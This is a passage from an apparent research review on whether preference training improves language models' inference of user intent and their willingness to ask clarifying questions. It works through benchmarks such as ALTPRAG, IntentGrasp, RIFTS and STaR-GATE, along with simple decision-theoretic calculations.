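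One of the paper's examples shows how this can affect the result. A nervous man on his first skydiving flight says he packed the parachute himself but is sure it won't open. His instructor replies, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The SFT model explained that the reply was meant to reassure the man and give him confidence in the safety measures. The DPO model also said it was meant to reassure him, but added that it sounded professional and that a joke would have seemed flippant. GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO model's explanation because it covered both reassurance and professionalism, as the reference did, even though both models had understood the instructor's intent.

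The DPO explanation was also much longer, at about 160 words compared with about 95. The paper limits every answer to 256 tokens but reports no correction for length. A longer explanation has more chances to match the reference. If each separate claim in an explanation has a 30% chance of matching a particular point in the reference, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, with three claims and about 83% with five. A model could improve its score this way without becoming better at inferring what users want.

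GPT-4.1's judgments depended partly on content, not only on length. In another example, a boy asks whether alligators leave people alone if they carry a flashlight, and someone answers that alligators have minds of their own. The SFT model's explanation, which recognized that the speaker was urging caution, beat the base model's longer one. Without a correction for length, though, we can't tell how much of an 80% win rate comes from better inference and how much from fuller answers.

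The size of the effect is another reason to suspect that writing plays a part. The paper reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model beat the 8-billion-parameter one in 66% of comparisons. By this measure, preference training, with a 90.4% win rate for the larger model, had a much bigger effect than a nearly ninefold increase in size. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap is about 2.2 for preference training and 0.7 for size. It would be surprising if a short stage of training improved understanding that much, and it is more plausible that the model learned to write paragraphs that score well.

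Some of the improvement does look like better interpretation. In one example with OLMo 2 7B, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother might answer, "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base model wrongly claimed that this reply doesn't necessarily offer to move the ladder. The SFT model didn't discuss the reply, and the DPO model correctly described it as an acknowledgement followed by an offer. The researchers chose this single example. Counting such errors across all 1,300 items would be a stronger test of understanding than asking which explanation is better.

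The researchers also compared GPT-4.1's judgements with those of two trained annotators, who rated 150 single explanations and 150 pairs. For the single explanations, the correlation between human and AI scores ranged from 0.65 for DPO models to 0.85 for base models. For the pairs, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.56 for base against SFT, 0.73 for SFT against DPO and 0.67 for base against DPO. If the annotators and GPT-4.1 each preferred the DPO explanation in 80% of pairs, for example, a kappa of 0.73 would mean that they agreed on about 91% of pairs.

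This check makes it unlikely that the results reflect a quirk of GPT-4.1, since people evidently see the same difference between the checkpoints. But people may also prefer fuller and better-organised explanations, so their agreement doesn't show whether the difference lies in the inference or the writing. If they graded against the same reference, anything arbitrary in it would have affected their grades too. A better check would be to trim all the explanations to the same length and ask people only whether each one gets the speaker's intention right.

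The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed all six models that came in three versions, including those built on Meta's Llama. The researchers warn that this may limit how far the findings generalise. This matters here because the preference data for OLMo 2 was largely synthetic. If AI judges tend to prefer similar answers, DPO may have pushed these models towards the kind of explanation that one GPT model would write as a reference and another would prefer. A model trained on human preferences might improve less on this test, or improve in ways the test wouldn't detect.

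ALTPRAG also tests something somewhat different from understanding what a user wants. The model reads a conversation between other people, and the literal meaning of each reply is usually clear. Explaining why a colleague would rather make a joke than give a straight answer takes skill, but a model could explain very well why someone might say "Can you shorten this?" instead of "Please summarise this" and still produce the wrong document.

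### Instructions that someone has to follow

Testing whether communication works is one way to avoid relying on a judge's taste. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) does this with a building game. Three language models, the Directors, are each shown one side of a structure made of large toy blocks. They have to tell a fourth model, the Builder, what to build. The Builder can place and remove blocks but isn't shown the finished structure. The main measure is how many more of the blocks are correctly placed after 20 turns.

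The game is hard because of communication rather than building. A single GPT-4.1-mini model that could see all three views and choose from a list of correct moves finished with 92% of the blocks in place. Separate models that had to talk to each other finished with 40%, even though each could still see everything. When the views were kept private, most teams of GPT models raised the share of blocks in place by less than ten percentage points from the starting board.

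The researchers then trained small open models to be better Directors. Unusually, their preference data came from choices made during games rather than from ratings. At each turn, three Directors gave instructions and the Builder chose one to follow, with the help of a tool that estimated how much each instruction would advance the structure. The chosen instruction became the preferred reply and the others became rejected replies, producing 6,201 pairs. The reward therefore depended on whether an instruction was useful to the listener, which is closer to what critics of ordinary preference data would want.

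The results were modest. Teams often made slightly less progress with SFT Directors than with untrained ones. DPO, which started from the SFT version, raised progress again when the Builder had been told how to interpret instructions. Most differences were within the margin of error when the Builder was the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. The effects were clearer with GPT-4.1-mini, but that model had also generated the training data. VanderHoeven and colleagues describe the gains from DPO as fragile.

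The pattern resembles that of the largest OLMo 2 model in ALTPRAG, where the SFT version also did worse than its predecessor and the DPO version recovered. The resemblance deserves little weight, because each trained Director played each of the 20 test structures only once, and the untrained Directors were already instruction-tuned, so the study's "base model" is quite different from a base model in ALTPRAG. More importantly, the researchers trained the models that give instructions, not the model that interprets them. The experiment therefore tests the skill that Nguyen's theory describes, anticipating how a listener will take one's words.

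It is still a useful warning about judges. The researchers asked a GPT model whether each instruction correctly described a block in the Director's view, including its size and layer. On a sample of ten games, the average score for Qwen3.5-9B as Director was as follows.

| Judge | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.5% | 84.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.0% | 76.8% | 75.1% |

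Both judges found that SFT made the instructions far more accurate, but the teams often built slightly less of the structure after it. The researchers suggest that SFT may have led the Directors to write safe instructions that sounded easy to follow but weren't closely tied to the state of the board. Preference training with DPO improved accuracy by 3.4 points according to GPT-4.1-mini but reduced it by 1.7 points according to GPT-5.4-mini.

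The Builder's results also depended on its prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role and the tool available, a prompt telling the Builder to infer what the Directors meant raised the team's progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points. Without the tool, the same prompt seemed to lower progress slightly, though the difference could have been chance. With GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors, it made little difference either way. The Builder's parameters were the same throughout, so someone comparing two checkpoints under a single prompt could easily mistake a difference in how the checkpoints respond to the prompt for a difference in what they can infer.

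### Theory of mind

Researchers have mostly used theory-of-mind tests to compare finished assistants with people, as Strachan and colleagues did, rather than to compare training stages. The tests seem well suited to comparing stages, because many of them have correct answers and they directly measure whether a model can work out what someone believes or wants.

Comparing assistants doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either. GPT-4 scored almost ten points higher than ChatGPT on Ruis and colleagues' questions when neither was given examples, but a better base model or better SFT data could explain the gap just as well as preference training.

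A controlled study would need to give the same stories to the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model and record both the probabilities of the possible answers and the answers each checkpoint writes. It would need both because a model can work out an answer without committing to it, as GPT-4 did with the story about the curtains. If the DPO checkpoint gave the right answer more often but the probabilities stayed much the same, preference training would have changed how readily the model commits to an answer. It would be much better evidence of improved inference if the probabilities also moved towards the right answer, and moved back when a detail of the story changed.

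### How well current models do

Recent assistants still make many mistakes about what people want, whatever preference training contributes. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 49 existing datasets into one multiple-choice test covering 12 areas, such as booking flights, customer support and scientific writing. In each question, the model reads a request, a conversation or a longer text and chooses the intention behind it from up to ten options. The researchers rewrote terse labels to make sense on their own. For example, "Uses" became a statement that the writer cites a paper to use its data or methods.

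The researchers tested 20 models in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. None reached 60% on the main set of 12,909 questions. They estimated human performance at about 81%, based on the scores and levels of agreement that the creators of the original datasets reported.

On a harder set of 470 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 16.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 11.7%. Seventeen of the 20 models scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing. These scores don't show that the models understand people worse than chance. Yin and colleagues built the set from questions that all of the open models had answered incorrectly on their first attempt, so those models were bound to do badly. The commercial models weren't used to select the questions, but they may well make similar mistakes.

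Selecting questions this way also tends to pick out those with doubtful answers. If 5% of the answers in the main set were wrong, about 645 questions would be affected, more than enough to fill the harder set, and a good model would be marked wrong on most of them. The human estimate doesn't help, because nobody gave the harder set's 470 questions to people. The main set is therefore the better guide, though some of the gap between models and people there may reflect the habits of particular annotators.

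The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 263,000 questions from the same sources. Its score on the main set rose from 38.1% to 70.5%, higher than that of any commercial model in the study. It had probably learned how each dataset's annotators used their labels, since it is hard to believe that it had come to understand people better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does. When the researchers left one area out of the training data and tested the model on it, the score still rose in all 12 cases, but only by about six points on average. The gains ranged from less than one point for scientific writing to 24 for general questions.

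The model improved consistently in areas it hadn't trained on, which suggests that it learned something general about identifying intentions. But the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on labelled answers rather than preferences, so it doesn't show whether training on judgements about which reply is better would also improve this kind of inference.

On *Implicit Intelligence*, a benchmark concerned with what users leave unsaid, the best of 16 models passed only 48.3% of scenarios. Results like these suggest that current training methods, including preference training, haven't solved the problem. But they don't show whether preference training helped or hurt, because we don't know how the same models would have scored without it.

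None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of preference training, because none compares a model before and after it. That comparison wouldn't require new data or training. Yin and colleagues tested 20 models, including Olmo 3, whose checkpoints are public. Running their main set of questions on Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints would test the optimistic view more directly than anyone has so far. Because the questions are multiple choice, longer or more polished answers wouldn't score higher, and rewording the questions a few times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

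## Whether models guess instead of asking

A multiple-choice question makes a model pick one interpretation. In a conversation, the model can also ask the user what they meant. Whether it should ask depends on how likely its best guess is to be right and how much asking would inconvenience the user.

Suppose a user pastes in the contract and writes "Can you shorten this?" without mentioning a meeting or a signature. The probability that the user wants a summary is 0.6. The right document is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. If the model writes a summary straight away, the expected value is 0.6. If it asks first, the user names the document they need and the model writes it, so the value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

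A judge who sees only the first reply can't see the document that the question would have led to, and may give the question 0.3 because it seems to do no work. The judge doesn't know what the user meant either, so a summary still has an expected value of 0.6. The judge would then prefer guessing to asking by 0.3, even though asking is better for the user by 0.3.

Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier reading, $c$ the cost of a question and $q$ the judge's score for one. Asking serves the user better when $p < 1 - c$, but the judge prefers it only when $p < q$. The two signals therefore disagree whenever

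$$q < p < 1 - c$$

With these numbers, that happens when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.9. Both favour guessing above 0.9 and asking below 0.3. If a request has only two readings, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so this judge would never prefer the question.

Training can turn this disagreement into a large difference in behaviour. If the SFT model asks 20% of the time and β is 0.1, the ideal model would ask 83% of the time with the values to the user as rewards, but only about 1% of the time with the judge's scores as rewards.

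The judge's 0.3 is invented, and a judge who thinks ahead might well give the question 0.9. But judges of single replies have to imagine the rest of the conversation. Researchers can check whether these judges undervalue questions in practice.

### Simulated conversations

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often language models use three kinds of *grounding act*, the moves people make in conversation to build or check shared understanding. A clarification checks what the other person meant. A follow-up asks for more about something the speaker already understands. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

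Clarifications and follow-ups are easy to confuse, so the researchers mention the test of putting "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K., do you mean a summary?" sounds odd because the speaker claims to understand and then asks what the other person meant, so it's a clarification. "O.K., when is your meeting?" sounds natural, so it's a follow-up.

The researchers took 100 written conversations between people from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. One participant in each conversation had the expert's role. For every message the expert wrote, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and told it to write the next message as the expert. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well.

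The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act.

| Setting | Follow-ups: people / GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: people / GPT-3.5 | Clarifications: people / GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.87 / 10.78 | 12.90 / 1.05 | 3.05 / 0.00 |
| English lessons | 12.04 / 11.56 | 16.59 / 5.68 | 3.77 / 0.57 |
| Persuasion | 8.18 / 1.66 | 6.11 / 1.80 | 0.28 / 0.00 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. This is a rough figure. It matches the average of the reductions they give for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarifications in the English lessons (84.8%). But the follow-up rates in the table imply an average reduction of about 48% rather than 64.3%, because GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many follow-ups as the teachers did.

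The counting rules probably widened the gap, because an acknowledgement counted only if the message contained nothing else. When GPT-3.5 wrote that it could understand why someone felt down and then gave advice, the acknowledgement didn't count. Any model that writes long replies would score poorly under this rule.

The figures for clarifications matter most for a request like "Can you shorten this?", but people rarely asked for clarification either. In emotional support, they did so in only about 34 of roughly 1,100 messages (3%). Helpers in these conversations also ask questions partly to draw people out, which has little to do with choosing between two documents. Still, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the same 1,100 places, which is hard to attribute to chance.

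The researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model used each act at the same points as the human expert. Average agreement was 0.11 for both follow-ups and acknowledgements, and almost zero for clarifications. People don't agree very well either. When pairs of therapists and counsellors independently wrote the next message in 50 emotional-support conversations, kappa was 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgements and 0.48 for clarifications, though the last figure is based on four cases.

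### Before and after preference training

GPT-3.5 had already been through every stage of training, so its scores can't show which stage was responsible. Shaikh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model, on example conversations and saved ten checkpoints. They then ran DPO on synthetic preferences from UltraFeedback and saved ten more. They had each checkpoint write the helper's messages in the emotional-support conversations.

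More SFT had no consistent effect on agreement with the human helpers. Agreement fell as DPO went on, and its correlation with the amount of training was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.78 for clarifications and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

The preference data may explain this. The researchers found a question in 13.77% of UltraFeedback's preferred replies and 18.35% of its rejected ones. Among pairs where only one reply contained a question, these percentages imply that the reply without one was preferred at least 57% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.29. As with sycophancy, optimisation can make a small bias much larger. If the gap were the same for every prompt, then with β at 0.1 the ideal model's odds of including a question would fall to about one eighteenth of their original value.

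That calculation probably overstates the penalty on useful questions. The search counted every question, including a quiz the user requested or a closing "Does that help?" Judges are also right to prefer a direct answer when the request is clear. A better test would count only clarifying questions in replies to ambiguous prompts.

The fall in agreement also needs checking, because the researchers started DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement. The margins of error for agreement are roughly 0.08 for follow-ups and 0.16 for clarifications. Since SFT made no visible difference, the ten SFT checkpoints were something like ten noisy measurements of the same quantity, and the highest of ten is usually too high. Later checkpoints would then tend to score lower even if DPO had changed nothing (regression to the mean).

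An overly high first reading probably accounts for some of the decline but not all of it. If the first reading were too high and the ten DPO checkpoints stayed level, the correlation across all 11 points would be −0.5, weaker than any of the three that Shaikh and colleagues found. However, these correlations come from a single training run, and a second run might have gone differently.

The paper also directly compares the SFT and DPO versions of Mistral and of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from Archangel, a suite of models that another group trained on human feedback.

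| Model and act | Rate after SFT | Rate after DPO | Agreement after SFT | Agreement after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: follow-ups | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Mistral: acknowledgements | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mistral: clarifications | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama: follow-ups | 15.2% | 11.2% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Llama: acknowledgements | 16.7% | 16.1% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Llama: clarifications | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

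After DPO, Mistral asked fewer follow-ups but acknowledged and clarified more often. The rise in clarifications means little, since it was only from about five messages to ten. The paper's abstract describes a reduction in grounding acts, but Mistral's combined rate for these three acts was slightly higher after DPO. Its agreement with people on when to use each act fell for all three.

The Llama results are better evidence of a decline. The feedback came from people, and the researchers used the suite's final models instead of picking an SFT checkpoint for its high agreement, so regression to the mean is less of a worry. Agreement on follow-ups and acknowledgements fell by more than a third after DPO, and by a similar amount after PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. But clarifications rose slightly after PPO, from 2.2% to 2.6%. The Llama base model had asked for clarification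 in 3.0% of its messages, about as often as people did, so SFT reduced clarifications more than DPO did.

These results suggest that preference training on typical data makes follow-up questions rarer and makes a model's timing less like a person's. They don't show that it makes clarification questions rarer. We also don't know whether the person seeking support was worse off, because nobody measured whether the human helper's choice was better.

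### Telling a model to ask

If models guess only because they haven't been told they can ask, an instruction should fix it. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarification questions to check its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, to use follow-ups, and to acknowledge what people said. They also told it not to overdo any of this.

GPT-3.5 still asked too many follow-up questions. They rose from 10.76% of its messages to 42.32%, about 1.5 times the human helpers' rate. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.16%, and their timing was slightly worse than chance.

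The researchers call the gain in agreement minimal. That is fair for clarifications and acknowledgements but a bit harsh for follow-ups, where kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26. If kappa compared whether each message contained a follow-up, these figures imply that with the instruction GPT-3.5 asked one at 64% of the points where the human helper did, up from 18%. The model asked far more often but no more selectively, since about 58% of its follow-ups came where the helper had done something else, compared with 53% before the instruction.

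### Real conversation logs

People in the simulated conversations were talking to other people. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead analysed records of people using AI assistants. The records came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and Bing Chat, Microsoft's former chat service. For comparison they used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

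The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. The paper therefore claims that language models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but this compares assistants with the people they serve. In MultiWOZ, the human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models.

Users directly corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns when talking to a model, and in 3% when talking to a human assistant. The tasks may explain part of the gap, since people bring all sorts of open-ended requests to a chatbot, and the researchers warn that the datasets are hard to compare directly. But if users need to correct a model six times as often, a model that asks no more questions than a human assistant is probably asking too few.

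Instead of asking, the models often gave more than the user had requested. Shaikh and colleagues found that the models did this in 45% of their turns, compared with only 5% for the human assistants. In the contract example, the model might write a summary, list the clauses that could go, and add some advice on negotiating. Covering several readings isn't necessarily bad, since one of them may be right, but the user then has to find the right one in the ten minutes they have.

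Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, a user's first turn had a 12% chance of being a correction or rewording, but after one such turn, the chance that the next turn would be one too rose to 30%. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or some requests may be hard and stay hard. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with the user rewording or correcting something they had asked within the previous half hour.

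The researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They sorted the requests with a small model they had trained to predict, from the request alone, how the user would continue. Where the model predicted a correction or a need to disambiguate, the benchmark counts a clarification question as the right response. Where it predicted a follow-up from the user, the assistant should ask a follow-up first. For a fourth group of requests, the assistant should just answer.

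Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23.2%. They did the right thing 96.1% of the time when no question was needed and 2.2% of the time when one was. The four groups are about the same size, so a model that never asked anything would score about 25%, and these models more or less never asked. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did no better than the others.

There is some reason to doubt the benchmark's labels. The predictor was only modestly accurate, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5, though the researchers kept only requests where its prediction matched what the user went on to do. A clarifying question makes sense for "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a butcher or someone editing a picture. But the benchmark also treats a clarifying question as the right response to "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people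 who type that would be happy with a list of common causes. Users can ask for more even when the first reply was satisfactory.

The researchers also used a predictor of the same kind to decide when to add an instruction to ask. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B to 54.5%, well above that of any of the seven models without the predictor. The predictor had an advantage because the benchmark's requests had been chosen using a near-copy of it. Even so, the result fits the earlier failure with GPT-3.5, since a model can ask when told to, but deciding when to tell it is hard.

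### Agents in 2026

The models in the Rifts study date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent evidence comes mostly from agents. They do more work before the user sees anything, so a wrong guess at the start can spoil all of it.

In *Ask Before You Optimize* (September 2026), Ge, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents ask enough questions before they turn a business problem into a mathematical one. A courier company might ask for the shortest routes without saying whether drivers have to return to the depot. An agent that assumes they do will produce a different mathematical model from one that assumes they don't, and a wrong guess could make the routes useless.

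The researchers give a precise criterion for when a description is complete. Let $P$ be everything the user has said so far, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ the plausible ways of filling in what is missing, and $\phi(P, b)$ the mathematical problem that results from filling it in with $b$. The agent has enough information when

$$|\{\phi(P, b) : b \in \mathcal{B}(P)\}| = 1$$

The standard is that every plausible way of filling the gaps leads to the same problem, and it is useful for ordinary requests too. A model writing a summary doesn't need to ask whether the user's meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, because the summary would be the same either way. It does need to ask if one plausible reading of the request calls for a summary and another for a contract.

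Ge and colleagues built the benchmark from complete problem descriptions by removing about half of the facts that could change the answer. This left 100 cases with 178 missing facts in total. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but never volunteers information. An agent gets credit for a missing fact only if it asks about that fact specifically, so "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no credit. The benchmark also records when an agent keeps asking questions after it has what it needs.

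The researchers found that strong agents often declared themselves ready while central facts were still missing, or filled the gaps with unstated assumptions. This is stronger evidence of guessing than a low rate of questions in chat, because the agents had to choose at every turn between asking another question and declaring that they had enough information, so they can't have overlooked the option of asking. Asking also had less of a downside than it would with a real client, since the simulated user never got tired of answering.

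Agents can sometimes find the missing information without asking the user. An agent with access to a calendar could see the meeting and conclude that the user wants a summary. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this ability with 205 scenarios on a simulated phone or computer. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The agent is supposed to notice that some files belong to active projects or have no backup, and leave them alone.

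The agent can't ask the user anything in these scenarios. It acts and the simulated device responds until the agent says it has finished. The best model's pass rate of 48.3% therefore measures how well it looks for clues, not whether it would have asked. The figure also doesn't show how often agents fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. But it does weaken the argument that a capable agent needn't ask because it can work out what the user left unsaid.

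### What questions cost

Asking too much is also a fault. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, citing 1999 work by the human–computer interaction researcher Horvitz that says an agent is irritating if it constantly checks its understanding. Both papers led by Shaikh add that questions can lead people to disclose private information. Neither paper measured how users reacted to being asked, so the evidence that models ask too little is considerably stronger than the evidence on how much asking people will tolerate.

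OpenAI seems to think its customers want fewer exchanges. When it announced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it promised "what you asked for with less back and forth" (reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). It also described a feature that shows users a plan at the start, so they can redirect the model while it works. This is marketing, but it shows there is a middle option between asking and silently guessing.

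The value calculation can include that middle course. Let $d$ be the loss from a wrong guess. Then guessing is worth $1 - (1-p)\,d$, and asking is better only when

$$(1-p)\,d > c$$

In the original example, a wrong document was worthless, so $d$ was 1. But suppose the model writes a summary that begins, "I've assumed you want something to read, not a shorter contract to sign." A user who wanted the contract sees the mistake at once and says so. If having to correct it reduces the reply's value by only 0.2, the reply is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 from asking. With these numbers, stating an assumption is better than asking whenever $d$ is less than 0.25.

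By the same formula, asking is better when an agent is about to do something it can't undo, even if it is nearly certain. Suppose it is 99% sure that it has permission to delete a folder, but a mistaken deletion would do harm equal to 20 times the task's value. The expected loss from deleting without asking is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 times the task's value, twice the loss from asking a question. Stating the assumption helps here only if the user has time to read it before the agent acts.

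OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has come to reflect both considerations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, one default in the first version was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". That version let developers switch off the conversational style that included clarifying questions (OpenAI, 2024), which makes sense when a program will read the output and can't reply. By 2025 the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

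For agents, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Under the Spec, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate". This is sensible, but it leaves the model with the difficult judgement of when to ask. The Spec is also partly a target for where OpenAI wants model behaviour to go, according to the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, so it can't show how often the models actually ask. OpenAI reorganised the Spec again in October 2026, around five values that begin with faithfulness to human intent.

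Another advantage of stating an assumption over asking a question is that judges who see only one reply don't penalize it. The judge who gave the question 0.3 would see a finished summary and score it at about 0.6, the same as a silent guess. But that judge has no particular reason to score it higher than a silent guess, because stating the assumption helps only if the guess is wrong and the user has to correct it. Preference training on first replies may therefore leave models just as likely to guess without saying so.

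## Training models to ask

Preference-trained models may guess instead of asking because learning from comparisons favours answers over questions, or because judges see only one reply and not what would have followed a question. If the second explanation is right, developers can keep preference training and show judges more of the conversation. In the contract example, a judge who saw the document that followed the question would score the question at 0.9 instead of 0.3, and training would then favour asking.

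### Why an uncertain assistant would ask

Shah and colleagues contrast two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In reward learning, a system first learns what people want and then acts on what it learned. Ordinary RLHF works this way because developers first fit a reward model, then train the language model as if the reward model's scores were certain. In assistance, the system starts out uncertain about the person's goal and learns about it while acting, so it has a reason to ask questions.

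*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the formal version, called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in a shared environment and get the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal $\theta$ that the assistant doesn't know at first. Let $u(a,\theta)$ be the value of action $a$ to someone with that goal, and let $m$ be the person's answer to a question. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\mid m\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,\theta)\big]$$

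The left side is what the assistant can expect if it hears the answer before choosing, and the right side is what it can expect if it acts at once. The left side can't be smaller, because an assistant that has heard the answer can still do what it would have done without it. The assistant should ask if the difference is larger than what it loses by asking. If no answer would change what it does, the difference is zero. Such an assistant therefore reduces its uncertainty only when doing so could change its decision, a point that *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) credits to Shah and colleagues.

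The inequality describes an ideal assistant that interprets every answer correctly, and such assistants have been hard to build. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work mostly covered small grid worlds with at most about ten possible goals, whereas its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same two players play repeatedly. But Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods for solving these games don't work when the goals and messages are in ordinary language. Most researchers who want language models to ask questions have therefore kept the usual training methods and changed what they reward.

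### Judging a question by its answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that judges of single replies prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even when the answer assumes too much about what the user wants. They proposed "double-turn" preferences, in which the judge answers the model's question and reads its next reply before deciding which first reply was better.

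The researchers simulated the judges, using questions that people had typed into Google. Several annotators had answered each one, and many questions had more than one correct answer, depending on how the annotator read them. Each correct answer stood for one user with that reading in mind. The model proposed six clarifying questions. A second model, which knew what the user was looking for, replied to each of them, and a third used the reply to produce a final answer. With $k$ users, a question's score was the share who got the answer they wanted:

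$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wanted and $\hat y_i$ is the one the model gave. A direct answer was scored the same way, except that every user received the same answer. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

Scoring replies like this makes use of disagreement that would count as noise in ordinary preference data. If three users in four want a summary of the contract, writing one immediately scores 0.75. Asking first scores 1 if the model then writes the right document for everyone, but only 0.7 if it gets the document right 70% of the time after hearing the answer. Asking therefore scores higher only when the model can make good use of the user's answer.

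Zhang and colleagues trained three models with DPO on the same pairs of clarifying questions, changing only the labels. One set of labels came from Starling, a reward model fitted to 3.8 million preferences between single replies, and the other came from the simulated outcomes. The table gives F1 scores for how well the final answers matched the correct ones on 1,960 test questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
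|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks: SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks: SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks: DPO, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks: DPO, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Looking ahead may explain only part of this gap, because the double-turn labels also depended on the correct answers, which Starling was not given. Every reply in these pairs was a question, so the comparison shows which labels train a model to ask better questions, but not which make it more likely to ask.

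In a separate experiment, the model could either ask or answer, and the DPO pairs included direct answers. Llama 2 asked a clarifying question about 12% of the time after SFT and 56% after DPO. The share rose from 40% to 57% in Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% in Gemma, and all three models' F1 scores improved, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. DPO made clarifying questions more common here, although it had made follow-up questions rarer in *Grounding Gaps*. The researchers didn't train a version of these models on single-turn labels for comparison.

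The models became much more willing to ask, but not much better at recognising ambiguity. Llama 2's choice between asking and answering matched people's judgements of whether the question was ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often but at random. It did somewhat better at answering directly when a question was clear and it knew the answer, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choice.

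### Questions that make a good reply likelier

A request for a book recommendation has no correct answer to check against, so in *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write an ideal reply for each user. They divided 550 everyday requests and 110 invented personas into two training groups and a test group, then paired requests with personas within each group, which gave 25,500 combinations in all. Mistral 7B, the model they were training, could not read the persona as GPT-4 could, so it had to ask a simulated user for the information it needed.

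Mistral held ten short conversations about each request. The researchers kept the one that made the ideal reply $g$ most probable according to the original model:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s}\; \log p_0(g \mid t, s)$$

Here $t$ is the request and $s$ is the conversation. If the user is a vegetarian who wants a pasta recipe, a conversation that reveals the diet makes a vegetarian recipe more probable. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the conversations they had kept and on replies based on them, then repeated the process with new conversations. This is SFT on self-generated examples, since the model never learns from a rejected conversation.

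After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks. But better questions seem to explain only a small part of this. When the original model wrote the replies using the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57% and was back to 50% after the third round. The trained model had apparently learned mainly to make better use of users' answers. Training on the questions alone made the model worse than the original, because it lost the ability to reply and kept producing questions.

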